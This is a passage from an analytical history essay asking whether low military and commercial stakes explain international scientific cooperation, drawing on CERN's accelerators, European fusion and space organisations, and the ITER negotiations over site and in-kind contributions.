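Low stakes were not enough to make CERN's members agree readily on their next big machine. They argued for years about an accelerator of 300 gigaelectronvolts (GeV), more than ten times the energy of the one they had. In *The European 300 GeV Programme*, a 1971 talk, project leader John Adams dates the idea to 1960 and the first complete design to November 1964. The CERN Council did not approve the machine until 19 February 1971.

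The original plan was to build a second laboratory elsewhere in Europe, and almost every member offered a site. In a preliminary study, *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s*, Pestre (1992), a historian of CERN, attributes this to national prestige and a widespread belief that the host would benefit from industrial contracts and new technology. CERN's supporters planned to choose the site last because they feared that a country whose site lost would refuse to take part. In December 1967 the Council voted to amend the Convention so that CERN could run two laboratories. Nine states voted in favour and none against, but five abstained, including West Germany.

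Britain refused to join the 300 GeV accelerator project in 1968. Its Nuclear Physics Board had recommended taking part and paying for it by spending less on older accelerators. The minister, Shirley Williams, told Parliament that the Board had assumed a British site, and that a site elsewhere looked likely (Hansard, *300 GeV nuclear accelerator*). Another minister told Parliament that the government had considered the industrial implications before it decided (Hansard, 1968). A British physicist could have used the machine anywhere in Europe, so the site would have mattered much less if research had been the only consideration.

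By the end of 1969 six states were willing to join and five were offering sites, but they still could not agree. Adams gives the choice of site as only one of four reasons. The others were that growth in science budgets had fallen from around 15 per cent a year to a few per cent, that a second laboratory would have meant running down the first, and that after so many delays the Americans were well ahead with a similar machine. Europhysics News (1976) puts more weight on the site, describing the 1969 failure as a breakdown of negotiations over where to build.

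Adams then proposed putting the machine next to the existing laboratory and using the old accelerator to feed it.

| | 1969 plan | 1970 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Site | One of five competing sites | Next to CERN's existing laboratory |
| Cost | The original estimate | About half as much |
| Start of experiments | After eight years | In the sixth year |
| States in support | Six | Seven in December 1970, ten in February 1971 |

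Britain was the seventh state. The Netherlands, Sweden and Norway followed, which left only two of the twelve members outside.

The new plan removed the prize that the members had been competing for, so the episode gives some support to the claim that low stakes help. But the plan also halved the cost, and we can't tell which change persuaded Britain. The episode does show that low stakes do not guarantee cooperation. The research had no more military or commercial value in 1969, when the members failed to agree, than in 1971, when they succeeded.

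### Leaving, and refusing to join

The Convention also allowed members to leave by giving notice once it had been in force for seven years. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, although Spain rejoined in 1983. In May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that Austria would leave too. Its contribution of about 20 million euros a year took up most of his ministry's budget for international research organisations. Physicists protested, and the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

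Austria was one of the six states that had supported both versions of the 300 GeV machine, and it had no quarrel with its partners. Low stakes may even have made it easier to consider leaving. Because CERN publishes its results, Austria would have lost influence, contracts and a place for its physicists, but would still have had access to the knowledge. A state that left a project on a valuable secret technology would lose much more.

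Other countries never joined. UNESCO invited all its European members to the December 1951 conference that planned the laboratory, but no Eastern European country replied. The break with Russia in 2024 also had a political cause, and colliders had not become any more useful in war.

The clearest failure is the Superconducting Super Collider. The United States started it in the 1980s as a national project and chose a site in Texas for an 87-kilometre ring. The US government hoped other governments would contribute more than a billion dollars, but very little of that money came. As the expected cost rose, Congress turned against the project and cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about 2 billion dollars.

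A collider in Texas had no more military or commercial value than one near Geneva. The terms for foreign partners were much less attractive, because the Americans had chosen the site and the basic design before they asked others to pay. European governments were also planning a large collider of their own at CERN, the Large Hadron Collider. The United States later helped pay for that machine, as did Japan, the country the Americans had most hoped would contribute to theirs. So the same countries were willing to share the cost of a collider on different terms.

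This comparison is the best test in the history of colliders of whether low stakes are enough for cooperation, because the subject and several potential partners were the same. The test is imperfect because the Large Hadron Collider was cheaper, since CERN could put it in a tunnel it had already dug, and the Cold War had ended by the time the United States agreed to contribute. But neither difference concerns the stakes of particle physics. Krige writes that many physicists responded to the cancellation by hoping for a world laboratory modelled on CERN. He warns that such a project has little chance unless it fits both the scientific interests and the foreign policy of the United States and Europe.

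### Other explanations of CERN's success

Since low stakes were not enough, something else must explain why CERN succeeded. The simplest possible explanation is cost. Kowarski recalls that around 1950 no single European nation seemed willing to pay to be at the forefront of high-energy physics. These nations were in the same position as the two states in the collider example, neither of which would build the machine alone.

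A 1964 meeting in Vienna is good evidence for this. Adams recounts that scientists from CERN's member states, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed whether to build the next accelerator together. They concluded that each continent should keep building its own machines up to about 500 GeV, and that collaboration between continents would probably become necessary above 1,000 GeV. The stakes were low at both energies, but the larger machines were likely to be more than one continent could afford. This suggests that governments share a project when they have to, and with no more partners than they need.

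Cost can't be the whole explanation either, because weapons and power reactors were also expensive and the founders did not propose to share those. Governments wanted partners because of the cost, and could accept them partly because of the subject chosen for the research.

Kowarski thinks psychological factors were decisive. The founders aimed from the start at a huge and precisely defined machine, which attracted people more than a general plan for cooperation would have. Scientists took part in every stage of the planning. Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, chose his expert advisers as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, so they had largely agreed on a plan before the official delegates met. Governments then committed themselves in small steps. The first agreement, in 1952, set up only a provisional organisation to do the planning, and enough states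 ratified it within three months because it cost them so little. By the time the permanent organisation came into existence in 1954, CERN already had 120 staff and had started digging.

A shared scientific culture made this easier. Many of the founders knew each other from Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, from American universities or from the UN's talks on controlling atomic energy. But Soviet physicists were part of the same culture and read the same journals, and their government still did not join CERN. Scientists can draw up a plan that governments find easy to accept, but they can't make governments want to cooperate.

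American support was also technical. In 1952 Brookhaven invented strong focusing, a way of arranging magnets that keeps the particles in a narrow beam and so makes much higher energies affordable. One of the inventors backed CERN's plan to build a large machine, and Brookhaven played an important part in the 1953 conference that reviewed CERN's design. Brookhaven was planning a similar machine, but CERN finished first, in November 1959. It is hard to imagine the Americans helping a competitor beat them to a reactor or a bomb, so low stakes probably do explain this help.

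The funding rules helped CERN survive its disputes. Members pay according to national income, on a scale the Council resets every three years. A budget needs only a two-thirds majority of the states voting, so no single state can veto it. States also choose which programmes to join beyond the basic one, so Britain could refuse the 300 GeV machine in 1968 and remain a member. Pestre considers this freedom essential, because it prevented one or two reluctant governments from blocking everyone else.

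These rules are partly connected to the low stakes. A government that loses a vote at CERN may have to pay for a machine it did not want, or do without one it wanted. It can accept that risk much more easily than the risk of losing a vote that affects its security.

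## What happened when the same countries attempted projects with higher stakes?

In 1958 CERN's members had to decide whether their laboratory should take up research on fusion power, and British officials concluded that they could not leave the decision to the rest of the Council. The dispute that followed tests the low-stakes explanation better than CERN's success with accelerators does, because that success had several possible causes. When the same governments tried to share fusion research in the same years, the stakes were higher, but they still had most of CERN's other advantages. If low stakes matter, the governments should have refused to share this research or shared much less of it.

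Western European governments attempted higher-stakes projects in fusion, nuclear reactors and rockets. These fields differ from particle physics in more than their stakes, so other differences might explain the result in each case.

### What governments kept secret about fusion

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all did their early fusion research in secret. UKAEA's *Fusion research in the UK 1945 1960* explains Britain's reasons. A working fusion device would give off many neutrons, which can turn ordinary uranium into plutonium for bombs. John Cockcroft, the director of the Harwell nuclear research laboratory, therefore pressed for secrecy in 1950. Donald Fry, who ran one of Harwell's divisions, worried that the basic ideas would become well enough known "for others to take advantage of them". Peter Thonemann, who led the experiments, thought that only commercial reasons could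 justify secrecy. Britain thus saw military and commercial stakes in fusion eight years before CERN considered it.

The three governments relaxed these rules in 1958, before a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. They declassified research on four devices that hold the fuel with magnetic fields, including the tokamak. They did not declassify research on inertial confinement, which uses lasers or particle beams, because its physics is close to that of a hydrogen bomb. In *Fusion divided*, the historian Barbara Hof notes that scientists developed this method only after 1960, so there can have been little work on it to hide in 1958. But governments kept the research secret as it grew, and by the mid-1970s they had declassified only part of it.

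The new rules roughly followed the military stakes, and so did the delegates' behavior in Geneva. Felice Ippolito, the secretary-general of Italy's nuclear agency, reported that the Soviet delegates spoke openly about fusion but revealed very little about other nuclear matters. *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) connects this with Ippolito's view that industrial uses of fusion were still very far off. This is good evidence that low stakes help, because the same people at the same conference were open about one subject and guarded about others. However, exchanging papers is a much smaller commitment than running a laboratory together.

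### The fusion study group at CERN

In 1958, CERN was about two years from finishing its first large accelerator, and its managers feared the engineers would then leave. John Adams, who was in charge of building it, thought fusion research could use their skills with magnets. Louis Armand, the president of Euratom, had money to spend and wanted a link with CERN. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had created Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957 to develop nuclear power. Seven of CERN's twelve members, including Britain, did not belong to Euratom.

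In May 1958 Adams and Cornelis Bakker, CERN's director-general, planned a joint study group with Jules Guéron, Euratom's director of research. Euratom would pay two-thirds of the cost and CERN one-third. The group would recommend whether European fusion research should take place in national laboratories or in a new European centre.

CERN's scientific advisers had doubts about the plan. Werner Heisenberg, the German member, warned that research on plasma (the hot ionised gas in which fusion takes place) would need an expensive new machine. Patrick Blackett, the British member, said that fusion went beyond CERN's task of basic research and could cause problems over patents. CERN publishes its results, but anyone hoping to sell fusion reactors would want to own the designs. Bakker answered that CERN would remain a "completely open institute", and the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi suggested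 leaving practical applications out of the study. The advisers accepted the plan on these terms, trying to lower the stakes by restricting the subject, much as CERN's founders had.

This did not satisfy the governments. France and Italy were behind Britain in fusion and saw the end of secrecy as a chance to catch up by working with others. When the Council met on 20 June, Fry wanted only an informal survey. The states outside Euratom blocked the plan, and Bakker had to shelve a press release he had already drafted.

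A week later the Council adopted a British version. The group could review existing research and make recommendations, but it could not do its own research or bind anyone, and Euratom could only send observers. H. L. Verry, who advised on CERN's finances for Britain, privately admitted that the British efforts might look like "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest".

On 3 July 1958, six days after the vote, Britain and the United States signed a defence agreement that restored their collaboration on nuclear weapons. According to Hof, Britain feared that a joint fusion programme would force it to share too much expertise of military and economic value and threaten its position as America's nuclear partner. Britain was about to gain access to American weapons knowledge, so it had good reason to stay out of a laboratory whose other members would expect it to share. It was not carrying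 out a treaty obligation, since the vote came before the agreement.

The study group met three times between September 1958 and March 1959. It found that Europe's fusion laboratories had 210 scientific staff and operating costs of 6.7 million dollars, compared with 288 staff and 28.7 million dollars in the United States. Despite this gap in funding, it did not recommend a joint laboratory.

Before the Council discussed the report in May 1959, CERN's leading board, which included Bakker, advised it to stay out of fusion, a field with commercial and strategic significance, and leave it to another European organisation. CERN's own leaders were making something close to the low-stakes argument. They said only that CERN was the wrong place for a joint fusion laboratory, not that such a laboratory was impossible.

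Adams kept the meetings going without much help from CERN. About 250 people took part over the years, exchanging reports and learning what other laboratories were planning. He described the group as "more or less a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds". The group disbanded in 1964 after ten meetings.

### Culham

Britain instead created its own laboratory. In December 1958 its planners recommended a separate site for unclassified fusion research, which became the Culham Laboratory near Oxford. Culham combined programmes from Harwell and from Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory. Because none of its work was secret, it could hire foreign scientists and collaborate with other countries. Britain was therefore willing to exchange people and results, but it wanted to control the laboratory.

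In November 1958, before he drafted the European group's report, Adams joined the committee that advised on British fusion research. He became Culham's director-designate in August 1959. He therefore already had a role in the main national alternative when he summarised Europe's options. He probably did not set out to stop CERN from taking up fusion, because AIP's *Article spotlight* (2025) describes him as having led an unsuccessful push for it to do so.

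The dispute fits the racing example, in which the leader prefers to work alone and its rivals prefer to share. Britain, the leader among CERN's members, resisted collaboration, while France and Italy wanted it. All three were considering the same technology, but Britain had more to lose by sharing it. "High stakes" is therefore too simple a description of the obstacle, because a technology can give one government a reason to share and another a reason to refuse.

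Britain's lead was also less secure than it had seemed. At the end of January 1958, Britain had announced a breakthrough with its ZETA machine, but Cockcroft soon had to publish a retraction. ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018) argues that the embarrassment showed the need to end secrecy in fusion research, but the episode did not persuade Britain to share a laboratory.

Some countries did not fit the pattern of a reluctant leader and willing followers. The United States was also far ahead of most of CERN's members, yet Cockcroft believed that it would welcome CERN's entry into plasma physics. However, it was not a member of CERN, and nobody was asking it to merge its programme with anyone else's. Norway and Denmark had no lead to protect, but they sided with Britain. For Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral, the military stake was damage to a reputation rather than the loss of an advantage,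 because they feared that the public would associate CERN with the hydrogen bomb.

### Were the stakes really the reason?

CERN needed its staff and money for other things, which would explain well enough why it dropped fusion in 1959 even if nobody had worried about bombs or patents. It had become interested in fusion partly to give its engineers something to do, and that reason disappeared once it decided to improve its existing machines and plan larger ones. Scandinavian physicists were also afraid that a fusion programme would weaken high-energy physics.

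It does not explain why Europe had no separate fusion centre. Kjell Johnsen, a Norwegian physicist in the study group, thought large-scale fusion research should be independent of CERN, but he was willing for CERN's plasma physicists to form the core of a new laboratory. Governments did not take up the idea. A second European laboratory might have competed with CERN for funds, but governments were founding several national fusion laboratories, which also needed funds.

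A more serious difficulty was that nobody knew which machine to build. CERN's founders had begun with a huge and precisely defined accelerator, whereas fusion scientists had several designs and could not make any of them hold a stable plasma. One member of the Harwell team returned from Geneva convinced that they "might as well dismiss as fantasy" any short cut to a reactor. Adams argued that Europe should study the behaviour of plasma before it chose a design. With so much unknown, it made sense for separate laboratories to try different methods. The United States also spread its fusion research across several places, even though it had no foreign partners to accommodate.

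This is probably the best alternative explanation of the study group's advice. But it doesn't explain why, in June 1958, Britain was already trying to prevent the group from doing any research. That was three months before the Geneva conference made everyone more pessimistic. Uncertainty about designs could just as well have been a reason to study them together.

Britain also disliked Euratom, which it had not joined, and preferred the European Nuclear Energy Agency, a looser body with more members. Euratom's participation was a large part of the quarrel, and Britain said it could support the study group if Euratom was excluded. But if Euratom had been the only problem, Britain could have proposed a full research programme for CERN's members alone instead of a survey. Cockcroft had also objected to plasma physics at CERN in November 1957, before Euratom had started work, saying it would change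 the character of the laboratory.

Later events suggest that cost mattered as much for fusion as it did for accelerators. In 1968 Adams again raised the idea of a single European laboratory, but Sebastian Pease, his successor at Culham, saw "no pressing need" for one. Two years later the UK Atomic Energy Authority judged that closer collaboration was becoming important because fusion would soon need very large equipment. Britain joined the European Community, and with it Euratom, in 1973, and then hosted the Joint European Torus (JET), a large shared tokamak that started up at Culham in 1983.

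So Britain eventually shared the research it had refused to share in 1958. By then the machines cost more, the tokamak had become the leading design, and Britain was a member of Euratom. Fusion power also seemed further away than it had to the optimists of early 1958, so the stakes may have fallen too. Any of these changes could explain why Britain shared its research. The members still did not agree easily. In 1977 Europhysics News complained that the politics of collaboration seemed to dominate the scientific needs of the project, although everyone agreed that JET was important.

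### Reactors and fusion in Euratom

Euratom provides a closer comparison because the same six governments handled both fission and fusion under one treaty. CORDIS's *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* describes Euratom's task as creating the conditions for the "speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries". Most of this task concerned fission reactors, which companies expected to build and sell. The treaty also listed fusion as a research subject, but fusion had no industry. The governments had to agree on the research programmes unanimously.

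Euratom's early planners thought that fusion was easier to share for this reason. In December 1957 a group of experts reported that fusion was a typical field of long-term research, where a common effort was particularly desirable. Curli adds that national programmes were only just beginning, and that the disputes over industrial applications seen with fission were unlikely.

Euratom turned out broadly as expected. It went into crisis in the 1960s, and governments questioned the future of its Joint Research Centre and other common programmes. The smaller members wanted a fair return and resented that France and West Germany, which had more advanced national nuclear programmes, attracted more of Euratom's money. Fusion was one of the very few original policies to survive. The Community's share of the world's fusion effort rose from 7.5 per cent in 1959 to about 20 per cent in 1968.

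This supports the claim that low stakes help, but the members did not build a joint fusion laboratory, even though Britain was no longer there to object. The Euratom Commission expected a common laboratory to cause even greater political difficulties among the six than it had at CERN, so it decided instead to pay part of the cost of national laboratories and coordinate their work. By 1963 it had a 60 per cent share in the Italian programme and 54 per cent in the French one, but only 33 per cent in Germany's main fusion laboratory, at Garching near Munich.

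The low German figure was deliberate. Heisenberg and his colleagues were wary of French predominance in Euratom and pointed to the military research at Saclay, a French nuclear centre. In the negotiations they insisted that the German institute should own its inventions and that its scientific director should authorise publications, and they did not want to have to disclose their results to other partners. Commercial and military worries therefore limited cooperation even on a technology that nobody expected to use soon. In 1963, however, Heisenberg told Euratom's president that the collaboration had been very fruitful for both sides.

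Fusion may also have survived because Euratom's fusion money supported laboratories that belonged to the members, whereas the Joint Research Centre belonged to Euratom. Governments had a reason to defend a programme that funded their own institutes, however distant its applications. Members still argued over their shares. In the mid-1960s, Italy complained that it received 14 per cent of the fusion budget while contributing 23 per cent of Euratom's total budget.

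Governments sometimes shared reactor research. The European Nuclear Energy Agency supported two experimental reactors, Halden in Norway from 1958 and Dragon in Britain from 1959. Britain thus took part in joint reactor work soon after it had blocked joint work on fusion, although reactors were much closer to the market. It hosted Dragon, and the project belonged to the organisation it preferred. Dragon is fairly weak evidence against the idea that cooperation requires low stakes, because an experimental reactor is not a commercial product.

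The United States used reactors to encourage cooperation. In June 1958 it agreed a programme with Euratom that included uranium supplies and several power plants, according to CVCE's *The causes of the failure*. *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (Krige, 2016) describes a wider American policy of using technological leadership to steer Western European governments away from developing their own nuclear weapons. The military stakes gave the United States a reason to share its technology, because it wanted its allies to depend on joint civilian projects instead of independent weapons programmes.

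But it was careful about what it shared. A country that buys reactor fuel does not learn how to make it, so the fuel supply resembled a black-box arrangement more than a joint laboratory. The episode shows that high stakes can lead to cooperation, but not that states will share their most sensitive knowledge.

### Rockets and scientific satellites

In 1964 European governments officially set up two space organisations, which had six members in common. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO) was for science and had a structure very similar to CERN's. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) was to build a rocket that could put heavy satellites into orbit. Satellite launchers use much of the same technology as ballistic missiles, so ELDO had higher military stakes.

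| | ESRO | ELDO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Ten European states | Six of those states and Australia |
| Task | Scientific satellites and small research rockets | A three-stage rocket for heavy satellites |
| Who gave contracts to industry | The organisation, from a common fund | Each government, for its own part of the rocket |
| Budget | A ceiling of about 306 million dollars for eight years | Almost four times the original estimate in the end |
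| Result | On average one satellite every two years | No satellite in orbit |

Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but refused to join ELDO because working on its rocket would jeopardise their neutrality, according to *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994). This is unusually direct evidence for the low-stakes explanation, because the two governments made both decisions at about the same time, with similar partners, and said that the military side of the rocket was the difference. However, neutral states have a special reason to avoid military projects, so the same concern may not have kept other countries away.

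The high military stake attracted President de Gaulle to ELDO. He wanted British rocket technology, some of which came from the United States, for the missiles of France's nuclear force. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wanted instead to show that Britain would be a good member of the Common Market. German engineers and firms wanted to return to rocketry and leave behind the memory of the V-2, the missile that Nazi Germany had used in the war.

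The members then shared as little as they could. ELDO's first stage was Blue Streak, a missile that the British government had cancelled as a weapon in 1960. France built the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. Each government managed its own part, while ELDO could do little more than check cost estimates. According to one witness, the stages travelled separately to the launch site in French Guiana in 1971, and each team brought its own computer programs to monitor its stage. The rocket exploded shortly after lift-off.

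Many people have blamed ELDO's failure on this lack of central authority. Amaldi, who helped found both CERN and ESRO, warned as early as 1961 that matching three stages and a satellite from four countries would be very difficult. Krige argues that governments kept control of their own rocket stages largely because the stakes were high. This let them decide how much know-how to release to their partners, and it protected firms that hoped for military and commercial contracts. If he is right, ELDO's weak management was one of the ways in which high stakes harmed it, rather than an alternative to the low-stakes explanation.

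He also gives a practical reason that had little to do with secrecy. Britain's Blue Streak was nearly finished when ELDO officially began, and it would have made little sense to hand it to an office that had only just opened. Blue Streak flew successfully a few months later, in June 1964, whereas West Germany started almost from nothing, and its stage failed on its first flight in November 1968. Governments might have divided the work the same way even if the rocket had been useless for war, so we can't attribute all of ELDO's weakness to the stakes.

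### Why ESRO also nearly broke up

ESRO launched its satellites, but its members quarrelled repeatedly over money. Britain, frustrated by rising costs at CERN, insisted on strict limits. The founders set a spending ceiling for the first eight years, and the Council had to agree unanimously on further ceilings for each three-year period.

Governments also saw ESRO as a way to build up their high-technology industries. They measured success with a return coefficient, a country's share of the contracts divided by its share of the budget. By the mid-1960s France had a coefficient of about 2 and Italy about 0.75, while Spain and Denmark were between 0.3 and 0.4. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites because its firms had little part in them.

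ESRO was therefore a scientific organisation with considerable commercial stakes, although most came from building the satellites rather than from their scientific results. It is a weaker example of low stakes than CERN, and comparing it with ELDO is more informative about military stakes than commercial ones.

The commercial stakes then grew. In 1965 an American satellite showed that communications satellites could be a business, and ESRO began to plan some of its own. This caused disputes, as we would expect if commercial stakes make cooperation harder. France argued that Europe needed its own rocket because the United States could not be relied on to launch commercial competitors. Britain thought the rocket would never pay for itself and preferred to buy American launches. At the end of 1970 France threatened to withdraw from ESRO unless its partners accepted the need for a rocket. Britain,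 Sweden and Switzerland said they too would threaten to withdraw if France persisted.

Yet the governments reached agreements in 1971 and 1973 by letting each state choose most of the programmes it would join and pay for. France took on most of the cost of a new rocket, Ariane, and kept overall control of it. West Germany did the same for Europe's part in the American programme that followed the Apollo Moon landings. The European Space Agency took over the work of ESRO and ELDO in 1975.

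Ariane had the same strategic value as ELDO's rocket, so high stakes did not prevent European states from paying for a launcher together. The difference was that France now led the work and paid most of the cost. This solved the problem of authority but gave France much more control than its partners had.

ELDO ended partly because of its failed launches, but also because the United States cancelled a joint project for a vehicle to move satellites between orbits, which the Europeans had assigned to ELDO, and because Britain was pressing for a single European space agency. Commercial stakes caused many of the members' quarrels, but also gave them a reason to stay. Part of their determination to agree came from fear of American dominance in high technology, and smaller states knew that they would have little chance of a space industry if the larger ones worked alone.

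The science programme was the only one that every member had to join. Governments made it compulsory because they feared too few of them would otherwise contribute. Scientific research had been ESRO's original purpose, but within two decades research received only about a tenth of the budget. It caused less rivalry than rockets or communications satellites, but governments were also less willing to pay for it.

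## Did ITER depend on fusion power being far off?

The Western European governments that argued over fusion, reactors and rockets were mostly allies. ITER, by contrast, began as an agreement between two enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union, and it is meant to prepare for power plants that companies could sell. If the low-stakes explanation is right, these rivals could share a reactor design largely because they expected the power plants to be decades away.

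### Two attempts at a joint machine

In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed designing a large tokamak with the United States, Japan and the European Community, under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The study was called INTOR (International Tokamak Reactor). *The ways and means of ITER*, by the historian Åberg (2021), gives practical reasons for the proposal. The next generation of machines would be expensive, and Soviet industry could not make all the components. A joint design had also become easier to agree on. Until the late 1960s each country had favoured its own type of reactor, but after a Soviet breakthrough with the tokamak, scientists elsewhere turned to the same design.

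Åberg writes that the INTOR workshops led to no concrete design. The historian McCray (2014) writes in *A (Con)Fusion of Money and Politics* that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended détente and stopped progress. For a while, Western governments continued without the Soviet Union. APS's *The ITER Agreement*, a participant's account, describes how a working group that grew out of the 1982 Versailles summit drew up a Western plan for fusion, which then led to talks with Moscow.

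The second attempt took place at the highest level of government. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted fusion on the agenda of Gorbachev's first summit with Ronald Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985. The Soviet foreign minister proposed the idea to his American counterpart, and the two leaders endorsed international cooperation on fusion in their joint statement. Reagan told Congress that this cooperation was part of a long-term effort to build a more stable relationship with the Soviets.

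McCray thinks fusion suited this purpose for several reasons. Scientists on both sides already knew each other and exchanged results. Clean energy promised to benefit everyone, and a peaceful nuclear project might improve the image of two governments that much of the world condemned for their arsenals. Practical applications were also many years off, so sharing the technology was fairly safe. Åberg agrees that the long wait for usable results made fusion suitable for diplomacy.

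So both historians think fusion's distance from the market helped, but it can't explain the timing. Fusion power was about as remote in 1980, when the INTOR effort was in trouble, as in 1985, when the leaders agreed to cooperate. The main change was that by 1985 both governments wanted something to cooperate on. Distance from the market explains why they could choose fusion, when neither could have offered a joint project on missile guidance, even though that would have been a more impressive gesture.

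Harding, Khanna and Orbach (2012), in *Science & Diplomacy*, give diplomacy a larger role. They write that diplomacy over fusion became possible only at the end of the Cold War, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the Soviet proposal of 1978.

Some American politicians thought the stakes were high even though fusion power plants were far off. McCray reports that they were reluctant to share manufacturing technology with the Soviets because of national security, or with the Europeans and Japanese because of economic competitiveness. A country can use better methods for making magnets or welding steel long before anyone sells fusion power. The low-stakes explanation therefore fits ITER's electricity better than its components.

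### Designing for four partners

The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community opened formal talks on ITER in Vienna in March 1987. They worked on a conceptual design from 1988 to 1990 and an engineering design from 1992 to 2001. Each already had plans for a large tokamak of its own, so ITER competed with national programmes for money. They went ahead partly because many of those involved believed that no partner could afford a demonstration reactor alone. As at CERN, cost gave governments a reason to cooperate that was unrelated to low military or commercial stakes.

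The partners insisted on equality, which sometimes made the project harder to manage well. Japan, Germany and the United States each offered to host the central design team, and none would withdraw. A task force concluded that a single site would be best, and its list of the disadvantages of several sites was twice as long as its list of advantages. The negotiators nevertheless split the team between Naka, Garching and San Diego, and made Moscow the formal seat of the ITER Council. They also created a unit of account, worth $1,000 at January 1989 values, to compare contributions from countries with very different wages.

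After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia struggled to supply the staff and work it had promised. The partners had a guideline for inadequate performance but worked around the problem instead. Åberg attributes this to trust that fusion scientists had built over many years. It may also have helped that the partners were still designing a machine and nobody was waiting for its power.

The design grew as each partner added what it wanted. Criticism of the project also grew in the United States, which left in 1998. Åberg considers national finances and politics decisive, although technical and management disputes contributed. The end of the Cold War had removed one reason for the project, and cheap oil had weakened another.

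The United States was also less interested in this particular machine. In the early 1980s about 30 per cent of its fusion programme went to tokamaks, compared with around 80 per cent in Japan, Western Europe and the Soviet Union, according to CIA estimates that Åberg cites. Many American researchers preferred smaller experiments, and the Department of Energy did not think a new source of energy was urgent. Japan thought it was, and wanted a machine that would lead quickly to industrial production. It stayed in the project, although a financial crisis led it to ask for a three-year delay.

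This fits poorly with the low-stakes explanation. If a distant market only helped cooperation, the partner that cared least about selling fusion power should have been the easiest to keep. The same low stakes that made it safer for rivals to join also made it easier for them to leave.

The remaining partners halved the estimated cost by giving up one of the main scientific objectives, ignition, in which the plasma stays hot enough to keep fusing without outside heating. By late 2003 the United States had returned, and China and South Korea had joined. India became a full party in December 2005, according to the ITER parties' *Joint Press Release Twelfth ITER Negotiation Meeting* (2005).

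### Cadarache or Rokkasho

The six parties of 2003 then had to choose a site. Europe offered Cadarache, a nuclear research centre in southern France, and Japan offered Rokkasho, an industrial site in the north of its main island. China and Russia supported Cadarache, while South Korea and the United States supported Rokkasho. Physics Today's *ITER Impasse Illustrates Challenge of Site Selection* (2004) reports that both sites had satisfied the technical evaluators.

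The dispute lasted about eighteen months. In January 2004 the US energy secretary declared the Japanese site superior. The New York Times (2004) reported that the French prime minister responded by threatening to leave the project and "go it alone". French newspapers suspected that Washington was rewarding Japan for its support in Iraq. Critics quoted by New Scientist (2004) alleged that Washington was punishing France for opposing the war, or seeking Japanese help with an expensive particle accelerator. These were allegations about motives, but McCray's *'Globalization with hardware'* (2010) also argues that the politics that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 helped shape ITER.

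In November 2004 the European Union's ministers approved building ITER at Cadarache even if the parties could not agree on a site. Physics Today's *Barring ITER Site Consensus, Europe Will Forge Ahead* (2005) quotes a European official who still preferred a consensus but was ready to build with whoever chose to join. Europe, as host, was going to pay half the cost anyway, so its threat to go ahead was more credible than the same threat from a partner paying a tenth.

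Europe and Japan ended the deadlock by agreeing on what the losing side would receive. The ITER parties' *Joint Paper* (2005) describes the terms for a "Host" and a "non-Host" without identifying either, and the accompanying *Joint Declaration* names Europe as the Host and Japan as the non-Host.

| | Europe (host) | Japan | Each other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 50% | 10% | 10% |
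| Components supplied | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Staff | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Japan's return coefficient, the measure that European space officials had used, would be 2, and Europe's would be 0.8. Their shares fell slightly when India joined. Europe and Japan would also each contribute 49 billion yen (339 million euros) to fusion projects in Japan. Europe promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general, and the parties later chose Kaname Ikeda, Japan's ambassador to Croatia. Europe also promised to support Japan as host of DEMO, the demonstration power plant meant to follow ITER, if countries built it together.

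This is the kind of side payment that can make an unequal deal acceptable in Grieco's formula. It worked partly because the parties could divide contracts, jobs and money precisely. But the negotiation was long, even though fusion power seemed decades away. Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) quotes an American official who did not expect fusion plants before about 2050. The parties were competing for things they would receive much sooner, such as construction work and a central place in fusion research.

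Japan's reasons for withdrawing its bid to host ITER also suggest that the prize was limited. ITER's international team leader, Yasuo Shimomura, told Physics Today that Japan wanted to save the project from further delay. The Japan Times editorial *Japan wins by withdrawing ITER bid* (2005) cited the projected cost and the promise of a significant role in later research. In both countries, scientists in other fields worried that hosting ITER would take money from their own work.

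### Why the members build the parts themselves

The members wanted their own firms to learn how to build a fusion machine. If ITER had collected money and chosen the best supplier for each component, some members might have paid for years and learned very little. So the members contribute mostly in kind. Each has a domestic agency that orders components from the member's own industry and sends them to France for assembly.

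Europe had used central purchasing for JET, its shared tokamak in Britain, and thought it more efficient. Other partners disliked competitive tendering and wanted less money to cross borders. The partners also disagreed about what firms should do. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Iterations towards a better future*, the American team wanted industry's best people to design components as well as manufacture them. Russia and Europe wanted the central organisation to supervise all industrial work closely.

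As a result, several members often make the same part. Russia and China make the same kind of magnet coil. Europe made five of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma and forms the first safety barrier, and South Korea made four. Akko Maas, ITER's knowledge management officer, told Åberg that any engineer would want a single manufacturer for the vessel.

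This arrangement makes delays more likely. Parts from different factories have to fit together, and a change to one can require changes to others. If every member's parts had to fit every other member's, the original four partners would have had six pairs of suppliers to coordinate, while the current seven members have 21. When a component is late or faulty, the central organisation often has no contract with the firm that made it and has to go through the member's domestic agency. The Council can reassign the work only if the members concerned consent.

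ITER's deputy director-general, G. S. Lee, defended the system to Åberg as the alternative to having no project: "Either one is not very good, but the worst is not doing it." This is plausible, since a member that felt it was getting too little could leave, as the United States had done. But ITER had to accept slower and more complicated construction in exchange for cooperation.

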